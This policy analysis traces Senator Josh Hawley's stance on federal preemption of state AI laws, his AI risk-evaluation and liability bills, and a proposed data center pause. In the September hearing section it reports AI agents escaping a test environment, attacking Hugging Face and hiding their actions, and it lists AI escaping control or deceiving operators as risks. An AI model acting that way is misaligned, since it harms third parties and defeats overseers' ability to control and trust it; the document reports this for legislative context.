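Hawley responded the next evening on "Washington Watch", a program of the Family Research Council, a conservative Christian group. He said the provision would have stopped states from banning deepfake pornography and from protecting children's images and communications online. As he understood it, no state regulation "that touches AI" could have remained in force. That would have been broader than the House moratorium of May 2025, which exempted criminal laws. The provision's text had not been published, so his description could not be checked.

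When the discussion turned to states like California, Hawley conceded, "I'm sure that there's some crazy regulation out there." But he thought this was what federalism was for, since the states serve as a laboratory. The concession helps his argument because he no longer has to defend every state law, only to show that the good ones are worth keeping even if some bad ones survive with them.

In the spring, Hawley had talked about artists and personal data. Now he talked mostly about children, and he pointed out that many of the states protecting them had Republican governors and legislatures. "Why would we want to cut their legs out from under them?" he asked. This argument was probably more persuasive to Republicans who associated AI regulation with California. But his opponents could address nearly all his examples by reliably exempting child safety from a preemption bill, which would leave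 him with the federalism argument.

Hawley blamed the technology companies for the push and said they were "willing to spend any amount of money on it". He expected them to try again.

### The executive order and the White House framework

Eight days later, on December 11, 2025, Trump tried again without Congress, issuing an executive order that told the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court and the Commerce Department to identify the laws it considered too burdensome. The order could not repeal a state law by itself, but states that kept laws identified as too burdensome could lose some of their BEAD broadband money.

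Two days before Trump signed the order, Hawley said, "We shouldn't be doing a moratorium. We should be doing something, though" (Everett, 2025, *AI regulation delays plague Congress*). Steve Daines, a Montana Republican, said he would rather see Congress settle the matter. It is unclear what, if anything, Hawley said about the order after Trump signed it. In January, he told Axios that he had spoken to Trump about child safety and about data centers raising people's electricity bills, and that he appreciated the president's position on the bills (*Inside Josh Hawley's anti-AI strategy*, 2026).

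On March 20, 2026, the White House sent Congress a four-page framework for AI legislation. It recommended a national standard that would override state AI laws the administration considered unduly burdensome. Axios' *Sen. Hawley says AI profits don't justify "destroying children's lives"* (2026) reported that the framework did not resolve Republican disagreements over protecting children and overriding state law.

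Hawley told Axios there was "a lot to work with" in the framework, particularly on child safety online. This was warmer than anything he had said about the moratorium or the NDAA provision, but he was praising the part about children, not endorsing the override.

Blackburn also drafted a bill that, in line with her 2025 position, combined preemption with federal rules, including a program to evaluate advanced AI. Hawley is not known to have commented on her draft.

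### Two proposals with federal safety rules

In June 2026 Representative Jay Obernolte, who had defended the moratorium in the House, published a draft with Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reported that it would override state laws on AI development for three years. This is much narrower than the ten-year moratorium. For example, Utah's chatbot disclosure law would probably stay in force because it covers how businesses use AI.

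In return, the bill would require developers of the largest models to publish safety frameworks, including information on whether a model could pose a "catastrophic risk", according to Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026). Trahan said the bill should "just be the start". Some AI safety advocates and Democrats disliked it because of the preemption, and one safety group said in June that the draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI.

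As far as the public record shows, Hawley has not taken a position on the three-year override. When Roll Call covered the competing safety bills in September, he pointed to his own.

The third proposal of 2026 came from private talks among Senators Thune, Cruz and Amy Klobuchar, a Minnesota Democrat. Reuters reported its terms on September 11, citing two Senate aides, a lobbyist and another person familiar with the talks (summarized in Stan 2026, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*). Developers of the most capable models would have to design them with the aim of preventing catastrophic risks. The government could block the release of a model it judged unsafe, and the company could challenge that decision in federal court. The draft would also override state AI laws, but the extent was unknown because the negotiators had published no text.

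These terms were far stricter than anything Cruz had offered in 2025. But the senators were still arguing about how far to go, and Gold (2026) predicted a "rocky road ahead" in *Disagreements reemerge in bipartisan AI safety talks*, although this was still the AI bill most likely to pass that year. Thune was unsure whether it would get "any traction".

Cantwell was not part of the talks at that point. She opposed a light-touch approach, and preemption if the federal standard was too weak. Hawley was not one of the three negotiators either. There is no record of his view on their draft, and his opposition in 2025 is not enough to tell how he would vote on it.

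### The federal rules Hawley wants

Hawley introduced his main AI safety bill, S. 2938, with Richard Blumenthal on September 29, 2025. The bill, the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (U.S. Senate, 2025), would set up a Department of Energy program to test advanced AI systems, defined as those trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations. Only very large models reach that threshold. The department would estimate how likely each system was to cause an "adverse AI incident". Such incidents include an AI system escaping human control, deceiving its operators or threatening critical infrastructure, as well as "a significant erosion" of civil liberties, competition and healthy labor markets.

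The program would work in three steps:

- A developer would have to take part and, on request, give the department materials such as its code, training data and model weights (the numbers that determine how a model behaves).
- The department would test the system, using attacks at least as strong as those it expected in the real world, and report the risks to the developer.
- Within 360 days of the bill becoming law, the energy secretary would recommend a permanent system of federal oversight to Congress, with proposals on standards and licensing.

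A developer that released a model without complying would face a fine of at least $1 million a day. But a company that took part and handed over everything the department asked for could release its model even if the tests went badly. The draft from Thune, Cruz and Klobuchar would be stricter on this point, because it would let the government block a release.

S. 2938 would still go well beyond Trump's policy. In June 2026 Trump signed an executive order asking the leading AI companies to voluntarily let the government review new models 30 days before release. Hours later, at an event near the White House, Hawley criticized the direction of AI and urged his party to act, according to American Compass. His op-ed that month, *AI Will Control Us If We Do Not Control It* (2026), discussed the federal government's responsibility for AI.

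In September he and Blumenthal asked congressional leaders for a vote on S. 2938. Several AI agents, systems that carry out tasks on their own, had recently broken into websites and computer systems. The senators wrote that this had removed "lingering doubts" about the damage agents could do, and that "industry-led evaluations are not enough" (Solender (2026), in *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*). Hawley described the bill more gently to reporters, underselling its mandatory testing and daily fines. He said he was glad the administration was already doing some testing informally and wanted to put "a little more process around it".

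The request was unlikely to succeed. John Kennedy, a Louisiana Republican with an AI bill of his own, told Everett and Gold (2026), in *Congress’ AI safety window is closing*, that passing AI legislation "would be impossible" before the midterm elections and probably also in the weeks after them.

### The September hearing

Hawley's other approach is to make companies pay for the damage their AI systems do. He and Dick Durbin, an Illinois Democrat, had already introduced the AI LEAD Act, which would treat AI systems as products so that people could sue over the harm those systems cause (Office of Senator Josh Hawley's *Hawley, Durbin Introduce Legislation Empowering Americans to Bring Liability Claims*).

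On September 30, 2026, Hawley chaired a Senate subcommittee hearing on attacks by AI agents. The best-known case involved about 1,200 OpenAI agents that escaped a test environment in July, attacked the AI company Hugging Face and tried to hide what they had done. Hawley compared agents to other products, saying that if a company recklessly makes one that crashes a hospital's emergency room, "it's the people who made it who should be responsible" (Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents* (2026)).

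The next day he and Chris Murphy, a Connecticut Democrat, announced the AI Agent Accountability Act. A Taiwanese news report by 葉 (2026), *美國參議員推AI Agent責任法案 防範惡意自動化攻擊*, describes its terms. The bill would amend the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main federal law against hacking. An operator would face criminal and civil liability for knowingly running an agent that recklessly caused damage by hacking. A developer would be liable if it failed to take reasonable precautions and knew, or should have known, that its agent could hack.

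The standard for developers may be tougher than Hawley described. He had talked about "reckless" design, which normally means ignoring a known risk, but a company that "should have known" might be liable without having noticed the risk. The final wording will matter, and the senators may not have filed the bill yet. *AI firms should be held liable for their models' actions, lawmakers say* (Graham, 2026) described it as introduced, but Hawley's press release, carried by Targeted News Service, used the word "announced".

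Paul Ohm, a Georgetown law professor, told the hearing that a new law might help because criminal hacking laws often require proof of intent, which is hard to apply when no person intended the attack. He thought state tort law, under which people sue over injuries, could already hold AI companies accountable in civil cases. If Congress overrode state tort law along with state AI statutes, victims would lose one of the remedies Ohm described, and Hawley's liability bills would have to replace it.

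The other Republicans on the subcommittee were mostly closer to Trump's position. Joni Ernst of Iowa and Rick Scott stressed the need to stay ahead of China. Democrats called for mandatory standards. The day before, AI executives had signed safety commitments at the White House, which Trump called "morally binding".

LaCasse reports in *US Senate subcommittee tackles rogue AI risks, accountability* that Hawley scornfully said the executives wanted to be exempt from antitrust law and to write the regulations themselves.

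### Whether he rejects all preemption

S. 2938 has no clause overriding state AI laws and no savings clause, which would specify the state laws that remain in force. When a federal law doesn't address state law, courts usually leave state laws in place unless they conflict with it or Congress has clearly taken over the whole subject. Utah could still require businesses to disclose their use of chatbots. A state could probably also require its own safety test for a large model, since a developer could complete both that test and the federal one.

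So Hawley does not think a national AI rule has to displace the states. S. 2938 would create an evaluation program without preemption, whereas Blackburn's draft paired its program with preemption. The liability bill would also keep a role for the states by letting their attorneys general enforce the federal law, though that is less power than enforcing their own laws.

Hawley's GUARD Act partly overlaps with existing state laws. It would ban AI companions for minors and require chatbots to disclose that they are not human. The Senate Judiciary Committee passed it unanimously in April 2026 (Office of Senator Josh Hawley's *Senator Hawley’s GUARD Act to Protect Kids from AI Chatbots Passes Committee* (2026)). A company could comply with both that disclosure rule and Utah's.

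None of this proves Hawley would refuse a trade. S. 2938 is a seven-year program meant to gather evidence for later legislation, and its sponsors may have left preemption for the permanent system. He also needs Democratic votes, and a preemption clause could have lost him some.

Hawley's statements leave it unclear whether a strong federal law would resolve his objections. In December 2025 he was willing to accept some bad state laws so that states could experiment, and that objection would apply even to a strong federal law if it stopped those experiments. But most of his complaints are about leaving people unprotected or letting companies write the rules, and a strict federal law could address both.

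Hawley would probably oppose any preemption without binding federal rules and might accept some preemption with them. His opposition is well supported, since he fought the moratorium and the NDAA provision on those grounds. That he might accept some preemption is a guess. Blackburn and Cantwell have both indicated what they would need before accepting it, but Hawley does not appear to have done so.

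### After the November election

Republicans lost their Senate majority in the November 2026 elections. The following week, Hawley urged fellow Republican senators to pass legislation, including a national pause on building data centers, before they gave up control in January, according to Newsweek's *Who are Josh Hawley's allies in national data center moratorium?* (2026). In February, he and Blumenthal had proposed a milder measure, the GRID Act, which would require data centers to have their own power source so that they did not raise household bills.

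The pause would put Hawley closer to Bernie Sanders than to most Republicans. Sanders has backed a national data center bill with Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez. Roger Marshall of Kansas has said he would support local pauses. Economist Matt Hasan told Newsweek he agreed with Hawley that consumers should not pay for the companies' infrastructure, but he called a nationwide halt "a blunt and economically costly response".

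A national pause on data centers also fits awkwardly with what Hawley said about federalism, because states that want data centers and states that don't could no longer try different policies and compare the results. He could reply that power grids cross state lines, but Cruz made the same point about AI systems when he argued for preemption. Hawley seems comfortable with a uniform national rule when it restricts companies, and he has mostly raised federalism when Congress was about to remove restrictions.

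The election makes another moratorium like the one in 2025 much less likely. From January, Republicans will no longer control the Senate's budget process, so they cannot pass preemption through reconciliation. An ordinary bill will need Democratic support. Opponents will therefore depend less on Hawley's vote than they did in June 2025.

He will also lose his subcommittee chairmanship, and S. 2938 will expire with the current Congress unless it passes first. But he and his cosponsors can reintroduce it, and Democrats will need Republican partners to reach 60 votes. According to Raw Story's *MAGA senator creating a mess for Trump over president's newest obsession* (2026), Politico had suggested in October that Hawley could help write bipartisan AI legislation whichever party won. Any such bill would still need Trump's signature or enough votes to override a veto.

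Preemption could well return in a form harder for Hawley to dismiss. Klobuchar and Trahan have both worked on bills that would override some state laws, and Cantwell, who is in line to lead the Commerce Committee, objects to preemption when the federal standard is weak. If Democrats negotiate a strict standard and companies insist on preemption in return, Hawley will have to decide whether states should still be free to pass stricter laws.
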